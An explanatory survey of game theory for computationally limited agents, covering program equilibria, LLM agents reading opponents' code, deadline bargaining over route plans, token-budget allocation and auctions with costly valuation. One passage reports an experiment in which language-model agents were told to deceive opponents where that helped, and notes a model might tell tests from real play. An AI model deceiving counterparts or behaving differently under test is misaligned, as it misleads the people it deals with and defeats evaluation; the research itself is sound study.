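Now suppose that each player can run at most 60 levels. The chain exceeds this cap with probability $0.95^{60}$, or about 4.6%, and the program then needs a default action. If the default is to cooperate, two copies will always cooperate, but an opponent could exploit the program by using nearly all its computation before defecting. If both players have the same budget in steps and simulating a program takes more steps than running it, the simulation would hit the cap before it reached the defection.

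| Action at the cap | Payoff to each of two copies | Payoff to a slow defector |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 5 |
| Defect | About 2.72 | −2.6 |

Defecting at the cap removes the reward for being slow but makes the equilibrium only approximate. A player could gain about 0.28 by always cooperating, because its opponent's simulation would never reach the cap. A larger ε nearly eliminates this gain. With ε = 0.2, chains average five levels and exceed 60 less than twice in a million games. A program that always defects would then earn −1.4, still far below 3.

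The opponent's program must also be unable to detect whether it is running in a simulation. If it can read its remaining budget, it can cooperate when some of the budget has been used and defect when the budget is full, earning 5 every time. The remaining budget then plays a role similar to that of the round counter in the repeated game.

*Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) removes the cap and reduces payoffs as computation time increases. Each step multiplies a player's payoff by a number slightly below 1, and a program that never stops gets nothing. A slow opponent can no longer exhaust the other player's budget, because a simulation of any program that stops will eventually finish. Even the game in which the higher whole number wins now has an equilibrium. Each player submits a program that prints 1 if the other program matches the agreed text, and otherwise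 simulates the other program and prints a number one higher than its output. The players share the prize, and any player that deviates gets nothing.

With three players, the simulations may never stop. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 0.95, for example, each run starts 1.9 new runs on average. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) makes the simulations stop with probability 1 by using a shared sequence of random numbers to fix the maximum depth in advance for every program. They can still use a lot of computation. If each program simulates all three at every earlier level, a depth of 10 takes $4^{10}$, or about a million, runs unless the simulator stores and reuses results.

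### Language models that read and write programs

For a long time, few experiments tested this theory. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) mentions only one published machine-learning study of program equilibrium. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models could read strategic code. They gave each model the Python code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

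OpenAI's o4-mini was right 87.6% of the time on the original code and 84.2% of the time when the researchers replaced all the names in it with meaningless strings. Mistral Small's accuracy on the original code rose from 40.2% to 79.7% when the prompt told it to reason step by step, so a tight token budget could make a model much worse at reading its opponent's code. The models also did worse on strategies that used randomness.

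Even imperfect reading might be enough to support cooperation. Suppose an agent predicts whether its opponent will cooperate, copies the predicted action and is wrong 12% of the time about cooperators and defectors alike. With the payoffs above, a cooperator expects −5 + 8 × 0.88 = 2.04 against this agent, while a defector expects −3 + 8 × 0.12 = −2.04. However, the test strategies weren't written to fool a language model, and a developer who wants to exploit the agent would look for code that it misreads.

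Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had pairs of Kimi-K2 agents write programs for ten successive matches of ten rounds each, and repeated the experiment ten times. Before each new match, an agent could see its opponent's previous program and the results. The programs could also read each other's current code while playing. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception, and others to deceive where that helped.

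The programs inspected each other's code most in the first match and much less afterwards, as the agents settled on simple variants of tit for tat. This makes the experiment a weaker test of program equilibrium, because tit for tat can support cooperation in a repeated game without reading any code. The agents still reacted to the code they saw between matches. A GPT-4o judge classified only 9.9% of their later strategies as unrelated to the opponent's previous program.

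Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner looked for equilibria by simulating populations in which the types of agent with above-average payoffs became more common. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, populations made up entirely of non-deceptive agents or entirely of deceptive agents were stable. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, the agents with no instructions about deception took over. The simulations compared the average payoffs of only three sets of instructions, so some other program might earn more.

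Duclaux and colleagues used agents built on Anthropic's Claude models to prove what programs would do. The agents wrote most of a 159,000-line formal proof over about two months, and a proof checker verified every step. More than half of the proof establishes one general result about proof length that other researchers can reuse. Duclaux and colleagues then listed the equilibria among eight of the programs in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Some guaranteed cooperation and others guaranteed defection. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players chose DUPOC with probability at least 1/9.

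### Model weights and prompts as code

For an agent built on a language model, the program consists of the model's weights, its prompt and the software around them. Two agents could run the identity test by comparing all these files. But agents that represent different people usually have different prompts, so they would fail the test even if they used the same model.

Publishing a model's weights doesn't make its behaviour easy to predict. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. A proof-searching agent that found no proof would fall back on its default action, however cooperative the network was.

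Cooper and colleagues also suggest treating the prompt as the program and the model as the machine that runs it. A prompt is usually short enough to read within a token budget. But the agent reading it also needs to know which model will run it, and that its opponent won't replace it after showing it. In bargaining, showing the prompt might reveal the lowest price its owner would accept.

Partial access can help if it reveals enough about how the other program will behave. Duclaux and colleagues tested this with the same eight programs, modified to cooperate only if they were at least 80% sure that the opponent was one they would cooperate with. Every equilibrium led to mutual defection when the available information removed 47% of the uncertainty about which program the opponent was, but a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared at 48%. They also proved that if both players can always change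 their program's action without changing what the other observes, program equilibria in fixed strategies give only the outcomes of the original game's fixed-action equilibria, which in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. Testing a model through queries doesn't solve this problem if the model can distinguish the tests from the actual game.

An agent could instead simulate its opponent by running the disclosed prompt on the same model, even without access to the weights. If one decision takes 2,000 tokens, Oesterheld's program with ε = 0.05 would use 40,000 tokens on average and 120,000 at the 60-level cap. With ε = 0.2, the average falls to 10,000.

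## Two delivery companies that bargain at a deadline

An agent can use its budget to simulate its opponent and predict what it will do, but in many negotiations agents also need computation to find out what a deal is worth. *Deliberation in Equilibrium* (Larson and Sandholm, 2000) studies two delivery companies that can either work separately or pool their parcels and trucks. Pooling may save mileage, but finding the shortest routes is NP-complete, and no known method is fast on all large cases. The companies therefore have to bargain over plans they haven't had time to perfect.

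Each company can use at most $T$ computation steps. It can use each step to improve its own route plan, the other company's plan or a joint plan, and neither company can see what the other is computing. The route planner is an anytime algorithm, which gives a usable answer whenever it stops and a better one if it runs longer. At the deadline, one company makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, naming the amount the other will get if they pool. If the receiver accepts, both companies use the proposer's joint plan, and the proposer keeps the rest of the plan's value. If the receiver refuses, each company carries out its own plan, whose value is called its fallback.

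A performance profile describes how a plan's value grows with the number of steps. In this example, both companies know all three profiles exactly.

| Steps | Company 1's plan | Company 2's plan | Joint plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 30 | 25 | 50 |
| 10 | 40 | 30 | 85 |

Larson and Sandholm treat computation as part of each company's strategy. A strategy specifies what the company computes next for every set of results it might reach, then what it offers and the lowest offer it would accept. If neither company can gain by changing its strategy, the two strategies form a deliberation equilibrium, a term used in the 2001 journal version, *Bargaining with Limited Computation*. Larson and Sandholm also require each choice to be optimal when the company makes it, given its beliefs about the other company, which rules out empty threats.

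### Why neither company splits its time

Suppose both companies know that company 1 will propose. Company 2 should then work only on its own plan, whatever company 1 does. Company 1 can't see what company 2 has computed, so those computations can't affect the offer. Company 2 will get the larger of the offer and its fallback. Only steps on its own plan can increase either amount, because they may raise the fallback.

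Company 1 therefore knows that company 2's fallback will be $v_2(T)$, the value of company 2's plan after $T$ steps, and that this is the lowest offer it will accept. If company 1 uses $s$ steps on the joint plan and the rest on its own, it earns

$$\max\{\,v_J(s) - v_2(T),\; v_1(T-s)\,\}.$$

The first amount is highest when $s = T$ and the second when $s = 0$. Company 1 will use only one of the two plans, so any step it puts into the other is wasted. It should put all its steps into the joint plan if $v_J(T) > v_1(T) + v_2(T)$, and into its own plan if the inequality is reversed.

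With ten steps, the joint plan is worth 85 and the separate plans total 70. Company 1 works on the joint plan, offers company 2 30 and keeps 55, compared with 40 from its own plan. If it split its time evenly, it would earn 30. With five steps, the joint plan is worth 50 and the separate plans total 55. Offering company 2 its fallback of 25 would leave company 1 with 25, so company 1 works on its own plan and earns 30, and the companies make no deal.

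The difference here comes entirely from the computation budget. With unlimited computation, pooling would never leave the companies worse off overall, because they could pool and still drive their best separate routes. But two separate planners make more progress in five steps than one company does on the larger joint problem.

The equilibrium also wastes computation when the companies reach a deal. Company 2 spends ten steps on a plan that nobody will use, because that plan guarantees it 30. If it helped with the joint plan instead, the total might rise, but its fallback would be 0 and company 1 would have no reason to offer it more than that.

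### Uncertain plans and deadlines

A planner's results usually vary from one set of orders to the next, so Larson and Sandholm represent a performance profile as a tree. Each level of the tree is one more step of computation, each node is a value the plan might have reached, and each branch has a probability estimated from past runs. A company that has reached a node only needs to consider the branches below it. Two runs that reach the same value by different paths may still have different prospects.

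The receiver's best strategy doesn't change, but the proposer may now gain by working on the receiver's plan. Suppose company 2's plan will be worth 20 or 40 after ten steps, with equal probability, and one step is enough to tell which. The joint plan is worth 85 after ten steps and 82 after nine.

| Company 1's strategy | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Ten steps on the joint plan, offer 20 | ½ × 65 = 32.5 |
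| Ten steps on the joint plan, offer 40 | 45 |
| One step on company 2's plan, nine on the joint plan, offer 20 or 40 to match | ½ × 62 + ½ × 42 = 52 |

The step spent on company 2's plan lowers the value of the joint plan by 3, but it saves company 1 from offering 40 when 20 would be enough. This works only if company 1 has company 2's orders and can reproduce the results of company 2's planner. If the planner makes random choices, company 1 can learn only what company 2 might have found.

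The companies may also be unsure when the deadline will come. Suppose they have the profiles in the first table and the deadline comes after either five or ten steps. If company 1 works only on its own plan, it earns 30 at the early deadline or 40 at the late one. If it works only on the joint plan, it earns 25 or 55, since company 2 will accept 25 at the early deadline. Working on the joint plan is better if the probability of the early deadline is below 3/4. With other profiles, company 1 might do best to split its time, first making a usable plan of its own in case the deadline comes early and then turning to the joint plan.

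### When either company might propose

If neither company knows who will propose, both have reason to work on the joint plan and to build up a fallback. Larson and Sandholm state that some games of this kind have an equilibrium only in mixed strategies. However, the inequalities in their 2000 example can all hold at once only as equalities, which would leave both companies indifferent between their options. A smaller example does have an equilibrium only in mixed strategies.

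Suppose each company has one step. Company 1's own plan would then be worth 30, company 2's own plan 20 and the joint plan 100. Any plan that gets no step is worth 0. Company 1 will propose with probability 1/4 and company 2 with probability 3/4. Each accepts any offer at least as high as its fallback.

Company 2 should always work on the joint plan. If it proposes, it can offer 30 and keep 70, so it expects at least 52.5, compared with 20 from its own plan. Company 1's best choice depends on what company 2 would offer:

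- If company 2 would offer 0, company 1 expects ¼ × 100 = 25 from working on the joint plan and 30 from its own plan, so it should work on its own plan. But company 2 should then offer 30.
- If company 2 would offer 30, company 1 expects 25 + ¾ × 30 = 47.5 from working on the joint plan, so it should do that. But its fallback is then 0, and company 2 should offer 0.

As in the invoice game, no pair of fixed strategies is stable. In equilibrium, company 1 works on the joint plan with probability 0.7, and company 2 offers 30 with probability 2/9 and 0 otherwise. Company 2 then expects 70 from either offer, because 0.7 × 100 = 70, and company 1 expects 30 whichever plan it works on. According to the 2000 paper, companies never need to randomise their offers, but company 2 has to do so here.

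The companies fail to reach a deal a quarter of the time, either because company 1 proposes without a joint plan or because company 2 offers 0 to company 1 when company 1 has a fallback of 30. Their expected payoffs add up to 82.5, although a joint plan worth 100 is always available.

### Why an equilibrium exists

The bargaining game has finitely many steps, plan values and possible offers, so it is an ordinary finite game and has an equilibrium for every $T$. This assumes, as Halpern and Pass's existence theorem does, that random choices use none of the budget. If company 1 had to use its only step to decide at random which plan to work on, it would have no step left for working on either plan.

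Bowling and Veloso (2011), in *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents*, contrast this approach with removing the strategies an agent can't carry out, which may leave the game without an equilibrium. They prove that a one-shot game keeps an equilibrium if each player's remaining strategies form a closed set that includes every mixture of any two of its members. Alice and Bob's ten-step programs don't meet this condition, because some mixtures of them exceed the budget.

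### Offers before the deadline

Real negotiators can make offers at any time. In *An Alternating Offers Bargaining Model for Computationally Limited Agents* (2002), Larson and Sandholm have each company compute for one step, and then one company may make an offer. If the other refuses, they compute for another step and swap roles. The companies have far more possible strategies than in the simpler game, but the equilibrium is essentially the same. As long as the plans keep improving, neither company makes an offer until the deadline, when the company whose turn it is makes the same offer as in the simpler game.

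In the ten-step example, company 1 has no reason to make an early offer, because the joint plan is still improving and company 2 will hold out for the 30 it can reach by the deadline. An early offer would also hurt company 2, because it would show that company 2 had spent steps on the joint plan and therefore had a low fallback. Company 1 would then refuse and offer less at the deadline. Sandholm and Vulkan (1999), in *Bargaining with Deadlines*, earlier found a similar reason to wait. A bargainer whose offer is accepted learns that it offered too much and could have done better by outwaiting the other side.

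If the companies have different deadlines, they have to agree by the earlier one, but the company with more time can continue working on its own plan afterwards. Suppose company 1 has five steps and company 2 has ten. At the first deadline, company 2's plan is worth only 25, but it will refuse anything below 30 because it can still reach that amount. Having more time doesn't necessarily give a company the stronger position, because that also depends on whose turn it is to make an offer at the first deadline.

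### The cost of planning how to spend a budget

The model counts the steps that companies use to plan routes but not the computation they need to decide how to use those steps. When the profiles are certain and company 1 knows it will propose, this decision takes one comparison. With uncertain profiles, Larson and Sandholm's method works backwards. It finds the best offer for every set of results the proposer might have at the deadline, then the best last step, and so on back to the start. They bound its running time by

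$$O\big((B_1 B_2 B_J)^{T^2}\big),$$

where $B_1$, $B_2$ and $B_J$ are the largest numbers of branches at any node in the three trees. With two branches at every node and ten steps, the expression comes to about $2 \times 10^{90}$.

This is a loose upper bound. Under the same assumptions, there are about 115,000 sets of results that the proposer could have reached at some point, and a program can store the best action for each. But this number also grows exponentially, and with 50 steps there are more than $10^{18}$ possible sets of results at the deadline alone. A company couldn't find its equilibrium strategy within a budget of ten or 50 steps.

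Planning how to use computation is hard even without an opponent. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, give the example of a newspaper company that has from midnight until 5am to improve delivery routes in three cities. The company does best by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second, which saves 2.5 units. With a sixth hour, it should spend all six on the third city and save 4 units, so it can't just extend the five-hour plan.

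They prove that dividing time across many problems in this way is NP-complete, even if the planner knows every profile exactly. The problem becomes easy if each extra step always adds less than the one before, but many algorithms don't meet this condition because they make no progress during an initial set-up phase. For a moderate number of steps, a program can find the best division by filling in a table. Dividing 1,000 steps among three problems takes roughly a million operations, which is far more than the budget itself.

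An agent could also include this planning in its budget, but it would then have to decide how long to spend on it. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, 2015) shows that this leads to an infinite regress, with each level of planning requiring more computation than the last. The paper studies single agents that are worse off the longer they think, such as a Mars rover planning its route as a sandstorm approaches. Finding the best time to stop thinking is at most polynomially harder than solving the original problem, but it may require running the planner to the end, which defeats the purpose. As a practical alternative, the agent can compare acting now with thinking for one more step, as if no further thinking were possible, and repeat the comparison at every step.

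Larson and Sandholm reject such shortcuts for games. A single agent with a slightly worse plan usually gets a slightly worse result, but in a game a small error can change the outcome completely. In the ten-step example, suppose company 1 underestimates company 2's fallback by 1 and offers 29. Company 2 refuses. Company 1 has used all its steps on the joint plan, so its own plan is worth 0, and the error of 1 has reduced its payoff by 55. A more cautious offer of 35 would have reduced its payoff by only 5.

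### Computing the strategy in advance

To handle the planning problem, Larson and Sandholm propose computing the strategy before the negotiation starts. In one of their examples, the companies know their deliveries by Friday evening and need routes by Monday morning. They could work out a strategy once from past weeks' results, store it as a table, and look up the next step each time. The table may take far more than a weekend of computation to produce, but the companies can reuse it every week.

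This works only while the profiles stay accurate. With $m$ possible plan values at each of $T$ steps, there can be up to $m^T$ different runs, or ten billion for ten values and ten steps. The companies need enough past runs to estimate the probabilities along the likely paths. In *Using Performance Profile Trees to Improve Deliberation Control*, Larson and Sandholm (2004) tested the trees on data and algorithms from two real-world domains and found that they were feasible and significantly better than established methods at deciding how to use computation.

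The profiles also have to be common knowledge, meaning that each company knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on. Larson and Sandholm argue that this is roughly true when companies have solved similar problems for years with published algorithms. It is much less plausible for two agents running on different private models. If the profiles are wrong, or the other company makes an early offer that the equilibrium rules out, an agent has to revise its beliefs during the negotiation. The 2002 paper acknowledges that this may take too much computation for a limited agent.

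When the proposer is unknown, the companies also need a slower, general method that is guaranteed to find one equilibrium but not all of them. If a game has several equilibria, two companies that prepare separately might choose strategies from different ones. *Designing Auctions for Deliberative Agents*, also by Larson and Sandholm, extends deliberation equilibrium to bidders who have to compute what an item is worth to them.

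### Performance profiles for language models

A language model that hits its token cap while reasoning may leave no answer, so it isn't an anytime algorithm by default. *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (2026) handles this by stopping the model at a series of token counts and asking it for a final answer based on its reasoning so far. For planning tasks, the score is the share of constraints the answer satisfies. Averaging the scores at each token count gives a performance profile.

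These profiles are uncertain even for a single question. In *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, Qwen3-8B answered the same number theory problem correctly after 1,478 tokens in one run and incorrectly after 3,032 in another. The paper's statistical model uses the text of the question to estimate the probability of a correct, incorrect or unfinished answer at any budget, before the language model starts. Using these estimates to choose a model and a token budget for each maths problem cost 53% less than a strong alternative, at assumed token prices. The success rate was 96.4%, down from 97.3% with the alternative.

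Language models are much worse at dividing a budget themselves. In *R³-Bench*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models six problems to solve with one shared budget. They also ran each model on each problem separately at several budget levels to calculate how many it could have solved with the best division of the shared budget. The best division is calculated with hindsight, but the proposer in Larson and Sandholm's model also knows its profiles in advance. Across six models and twelve combinations of subject, budget and tool access, the best division beat the model's own in 71 of 72 cases and tied in the other. On maths problems without tools, with a fifth of the budget it would normally use, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved an average of 2.34 problems out of six, while the best division would have solved 3.94.

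Part of the difficulty is that models tend to use their budget on problems in the order they appear. Wang and colleagues randomised the order, but every model working without tools still did worse on the last problem than on the first at both budget levels. Under the tighter budget, the first problem took up 20.5% to 52.9% of the output.

Wang and colleagues told three models with tools to try every problem once before taking a second action on any. This rule raised all three models' coding scores, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rose from 2.60 to 4.10. But Hy-3's abstract reasoning score fell from 1.22 to 0.48. Wang and colleagues suggest that the rule works for coding because tests and compilers quickly show which problems are worth more effort.

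Agents can also use part of their budget to decide how to use the rest. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) adds an explicit step for this, which improved results in every matched comparison at the main budget settings, across four benchmarks and three frontier models. Lin's regress may therefore matter less in practice, since one rough level of planning can be worth the computation it takes. *ROI-Reasoning* (2026) moves much of the planning into training. It teaches a model to estimate how much computation each problem will need, then trains it with reinforcement learning to divide a fixed token budget and skip problems that aren't worth the tokens. This resembles Larson and Sandholm's proposal to prepare a strategy in advance, but a bargaining agent would also need training data on how the other side's plans improve with computation.

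## Sealed-bid auctions whose bidders must compute their own values

The delivery companies needed an equilibrium because each one's best choice depended on the other's. Some auctions are designed to remove this dependence. In a second-price auction, or Vickrey auction, each bidder submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If a bidder knows what the item is worth to it, bidding exactly that value is a dominant strategy, meaning a best response whatever the others do.

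Suppose an item is worth 60 to a bidder and the winner pays the highest rival bid. The bidder's own bid then affects whether it wins but not the price it pays. Winning gains it 10 if the highest rival bid is 50 and loses it 10 if that bid is 70. A bid of 60 wins exactly when winning is profitable. William Vickrey's 1961 paper *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* analysed auctions of this kind, and the auction for inference that Artola Velasco and colleagues propose uses the same rule.

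This looks ideal for an agent that has a small budget and already knows its value, because the agent doesn't have to predict its rivals or find an equilibrium.

### What it is worth to learn a value

*Issues in Computational Vickrey Auctions* (Sandholm, 2000) describes limits of the second-price auction among computational agents. One is that a bidder unsure of its own value may have to think about its rivals before deciding whether to compute that value.

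Suppose the value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Without computing, the bidder should bid the average, 0.5. If the highest rival bid is $b$, it then expects $\max(0, \tfrac12 - b)$. If it learns its value first, it expects $(1-b)^2/2$. The difference is what learning is worth:

| Highest rival bid | Payoff without learning | Payoff with learning | Worth of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
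| 0.1 | 0.400 | 0.405 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

If the rival bids 0.1, the bidder almost always wants to win, so learning its value rarely changes the result. If computing lowers its payoff by 0.05, the bidder should compute only when the rival's bid is between about 0.32 and 0.68. It should still bid its best estimate of its value, but whether it should improve that estimate depends on the rival's bid.

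The rival may face the same choice. With two such bidders and a computation penalty of 0.08, a bidder's expected payoffs are:

| | Rival computes | Rival doesn't compute |
|---|---|---|
| Bidder computes | 0.087 | 0.045 |
| Bidder doesn't compute | 0.125 | 0 |

Neither bidder has a dominant strategy, because each does best to compute only if the other doesn't. The game has one equilibrium in which only the first bidder computes, one in which only the second does, and one in which both choose at random whether to compute.

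### One computation and two auctions

Under a hard cap, computing doesn't lower a bidder's payoff. A bidder in a single auction can use its whole budget to compute its value and bid the result, whatever its rivals do, so it has a dominant strategy again.

However, this assumes there is only one way to use the budget. Suppose the bidder has enough budget to answer just one yes-or-no question about its value.

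| Question | Payoff if rival bids 0.5 | Payoff if rival bids 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the value above 0.5? | 0.125 | 0.400 |
| Is the value above 0.1? | 0.045 | 0.405 |

Even in a single auction, a language model may be able to investigate an item in several ways but have only enough tokens for one. Which investigation is most useful depends on the rival's bid.

The problem is larger when an agent bids in several auctions with a shared budget. Suppose it faces a rival bid of 0.5 in one auction and 0.1 in another, and can compute only one of its two values. Computing the first gives it a total of 0.125 + 0.400 = 0.525, and computing the second gives 0 + 0.405 = 0.405. It should therefore compute the first, or the second if the rival bids were swapped.

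If two agents with this budget compete for the same two items, each prefers to compute the value that the other doesn't. Each expects a payoff of 0.25 if they choose different items and 0.167 if they choose the same one. Choosing different items is an equilibrium, but the agents have to coordinate on who chooses which. Two agents built on the same model might both start with the first item on the list, since Wang and colleagues found that models tend to use their budget on problems in the order they appear. Choosing at random is also an equilibrium, with an expected payoff of 0.208 for each agent. Larson and Sandholm proposed a "miscomputing ratio" to measure losses from selfish choices about computation separately from losses from selfish bidding.

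### Computing a rival's value

A bidder might also compute what the item is worth to another bidder. *Costly Valuation Computation in Auctions* (Larson and Sandholm, 2001) studies when this happens in a deliberation equilibrium. It calls strategic computation strong if a bidder runs computations on a rival's value, and weak if the bidder only uses what it already knows about how the rival's computation is likely to go.

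The table shows whether bidders may do either in equilibrium. In an English auction, open bids raise the price. In a Dutch auction, the price falls until a bidder accepts it. The generalized Vickrey auction extends the second-price rule to several items.

| Auction | Fully rational bidders | Hard cap | Priced computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price, one item | No | No | Yes |
| English, one item | No | No | Yes |
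| First-price sealed-bid, one item | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dutch, one item | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Generalized Vickrey, predictable computation | No | Weak only | Weak only |
| Generalized Vickrey, unpredictable computation | No | Yes | Yes |

In first-price and Dutch auctions, the winner pays its own bid, so every bidder wants to know its rivals' values to judge how low it can bid and still win. In a second-price auction, a bidder may compute a rival's value to avoid wasting computation on an auction it can't win.

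Suppose the item is worth 0 or 160 to a bidder, with equal probability, and finding out lowers the bidder's payoff by 10. The item is worth 80 or 200 to the rival, also with equal probability, and learning the rival's value through a quick check lowers the bidder's payoff by 2.

| Strategy | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Bid the average value of 80 without computing | 0 |
| Compute own value and bid it | ¼ × 80 − 10 = 10 |
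| Check the rival, then compute own value only if the rival's is 80 | ½ × (½ × 80 − 10) − 2 = 13 |

Checking the rival is worthwhile here because it has a 50% chance of avoiding a computation that costs five times as much. If a hard cap allowed only one of these computations, the bidder would ignore the rival, because it would expect 20 from computing its own value and 0 from checking the rival.

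An English auction reveals some of this information through the bids. Larson and Sandholm show that if the results of computation are uncertain for at most one bidder, nobody computes a rival's value. A bidder whose results are predictable can bid up to what the item will be worth after computation, and compute only if it wins. But if the results are uncertain for several bidders, one of them may do best to compute a rival's value and use it to decide whether to drop out.

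### Why a better auction may not exist

Larson and Sandholm, in *Strategic Deliberation and Truthful Revelation* (2004), proved that no auction can guarantee all of the following:

- The auctioneer doesn't compute the bidders' values for them.
- No bidder computes a rival's value in equilibrium.
- No bidder gains from a report that would make others rule out its actual estimate.
- The bidders' choices affect the result.

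Any three are compatible. For example, giving the item to a random bidder satisfies the first three. Larson and Sandholm sketch the proof for auctions in which bidders report only values. They can always construct a sealed-bid case like the one above, in which a bidder gains by checking a rival's value first. An auction with several rounds could reveal enough to make the check unnecessary, but a bidder could then pretend to have a high value so that its rival gives up before computing.

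The result depends on bidders being charged for computation. In Larson and Sandholm's own comparison, a second-price auction for one item has no strategic computation under a hard cap, so it can meet all four conditions. The proof also requires that bidders can compute each other's values. Thompson and Leyton-Brown (2011), in *Dominant-Strategy Auction Design for Agents with Uncertain, Private Values*, point out that this isn't always possible. For example, company 1 might lack company 2's data, such as its delivery orders.

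### When a truthful report is too long

Auction designers usually simplify their search with the revelation principle, which states that any equilibrium result of any set of rules can also be produced by rules under which it is an equilibrium for everyone to report their type truthfully. Under the new rules, the auctioneer carries out each bidder's old strategy on its behalf. A designer can therefore consider only auctions in which bidders report their types directly.

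Halpern and Pass show that this fails when reporting a type uses too much of a player's budget. In their example, two players each have an $n$-bit string, and the strings are either identical or match in at most $k$ positions. Each player earns 1 if it correctly says whether the strings are identical and has sent fewer than $k + 2$ bits, and 0 otherwise.

With $n = 1{,}000$ and $k = 9$, each player can send its first ten bits to a trusted go-between, which tells them whether the bits match. Different strings can't match in all ten positions, so the answer is always right and both players earn 1, which is an equilibrium. If the go-between asks for the whole type, a truthful player has to send 1,000 bits and earns 0. No go-between can make truthful reporting of the whole type an equilibrium. The payoff rule works like a cap on communication, so the example applies directly to agents with a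 limit on output tokens.

Versions of the principle still hold if the auctioneer runs or directs the bidders' computations. In Larson and Sandholm's version, bidders submit their algorithms, performance profiles and problem data, and the auctioneer computes everything. For a language-model agent, this could mean handing over its prompt, documents and model. In Thompson and Leyton-Brown's version, the auctioneer tells each bidder which computation to perform and asks for the result. They use this as a tool for proofs and consider it impractical, because the auctioneer would have to know in detail how every bidder computes.

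### Auctions for combinations of items

Long reports are a practical problem in combinatorial auctions, where bidders can bid on bundles of items, because 20 items form 1,048,575 possible bundles. In the generalized Vickrey auction, each bidder reports a value for every bundle. The auctioneer then finds the allocation with the highest total value and charges each winner the amount by which its presence reduces the value that the others get. Finding the best allocation is NP-complete, so the auctioneer may run out of computation too.

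Bidders can gain by bidding untruthfully when an auction uses a faster, imperfect algorithm to allocate items. Nisan and Ronen (2007), in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, give an example with three bidders who value an item at $2 million, $1.7 million and $1 million. If the algorithm mistakenly gives the item to the second-highest bidder, who pays the third-highest bid, the top bidder can gain $1 million by bidding just under $1.7 million. The displaced bidder can then gain by bidding lower still, and so on. Nisan and Ronen also prove that if such an auction is truthful but doesn't always find the best allocation, it must sometimes withhold an item from the only bidder who wants it.

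In their alternative, the second-chance mechanism, each bidder reports its values along with a small program, called an appeal, that can suggest different inputs to the auctioneer's algorithm. The auctioneer runs the algorithm on the original reports and on each suggestion, then keeps the allocation that is best by the original reports. Suppose a bidder values a pair of items at $3 million and either one alone at $1 million, but has noticed that the algorithm often does better when the bidder reports 0 for the single items. The bidder can report its true values and have its appeal test the false ones.

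Nisan and Ronen use a weaker standard than ordinary equilibrium, called feasible dominance, because they don't expect bidders to reach an ordinary equilibrium. Finding a best response appears to be at least as hard as finding the best allocation the algorithm can produce. A choice is feasibly dominant if the bidder knows of no situation in which another choice would be better. They argue that, under reasonable assumptions about what bidders know, truthful reports with suitable appeals meet this standard and take only polynomial time to prepare.

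The mechanism works under a hard cap on the auctioneer's computation. If the algorithm and each appeal may use at most $T$ steps, the total number of steps grows in proportion to $T$ times the number of bidders. If everyone is truthful, the allocation is at least as good as the algorithm's own. But feasible dominance depends on what a bidder currently knows, so a bidder with a larger budget might discover a profitable lie. The mechanism also assumes that bidders already know their values, so it doesn't help a capped agent choose which of its million bundles to evaluate.

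### Clock auctions and posted prices

Other designs require less information from bidders. In 2017 the economist Shengwu Li defined a rule as obviously strategy-proof if, at any point where a bidder might abandon the truthful strategy, the worst result of continuing is at least as good as the best result of abandoning it. A sealed second-price auction is not obviously strategy-proof. If an item is worth 60 to a bidder, a truthful bid might lose and earn 0, while a bid of 70 might win at a price of 0 and earn 60. The bidder has to compare the two bids against the same rival bid to see that lying doesn't help.

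In a clock auction, the price rises steadily, and each bidder stays in until it decides to quit. If the price is 50 and a bidder values the item at 60, quitting earns 0, while staying until 60 earns at least 0, so staying can't do worse. An agent with a fixed inference budget that knows its value only needs to compare that value with the price at each step.

Clock auctions can also help an agent that doesn't know its value. Suppose the agent with two auctions and one computation faces clocks that run at the same time. The rival in one auction quits at 0.1, so the agent wins there without computing and can use its computation in the other auction when the price reaches 0.5. It gets the full 0.525 without predicting either bid. The agent still has no dominant strategy in general, because both prices might reach 0.5 and because, if agents pay for computation, it could do better by studying a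 rival.

With a posted price, a bidder doesn't need to predict what its rivals will do. In Thompson and Leyton-Brown's sequential version, the seller offers the item at a set price to one bidder at a time until one accepts. They prove that every bidder then has a dominant strategy, even when computation carries a penalty, provided that its value is private and it can compute only its own. Its rivals may determine whether it gets an offer, but they can't change the price it would pay or what the item is worth to it. At a price of 0.5, learning the value in the earlier example is worth 0.125, so the bidder should compute if the penalty is less than that. Thompson and Leyton-Brown also show that, in some settings, posted prices can achieve any result that another kind of auction can achieve in dominant strategies.

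The seller can use prices to decide who computes. *Optimal Auction Design for Agents with Hard Valuation Problems* (Parkes, 1999) has a similar aim, which is to get the right bidders to compute for the right amount of time. With the earlier penalty of 0.08 for computing, the seller could offer the item to the first bidder at 0.5 and, if the first bidder declines, to the second at 0.3. The first would compute, and the second would accept without computing. The item would go to a bidder that values it at 0.625 on average, compared with 0.667 if both computed and the higher value won. After subtracting the penalties, the average is higher with posted prices, at 0.545 compared with 0.507.

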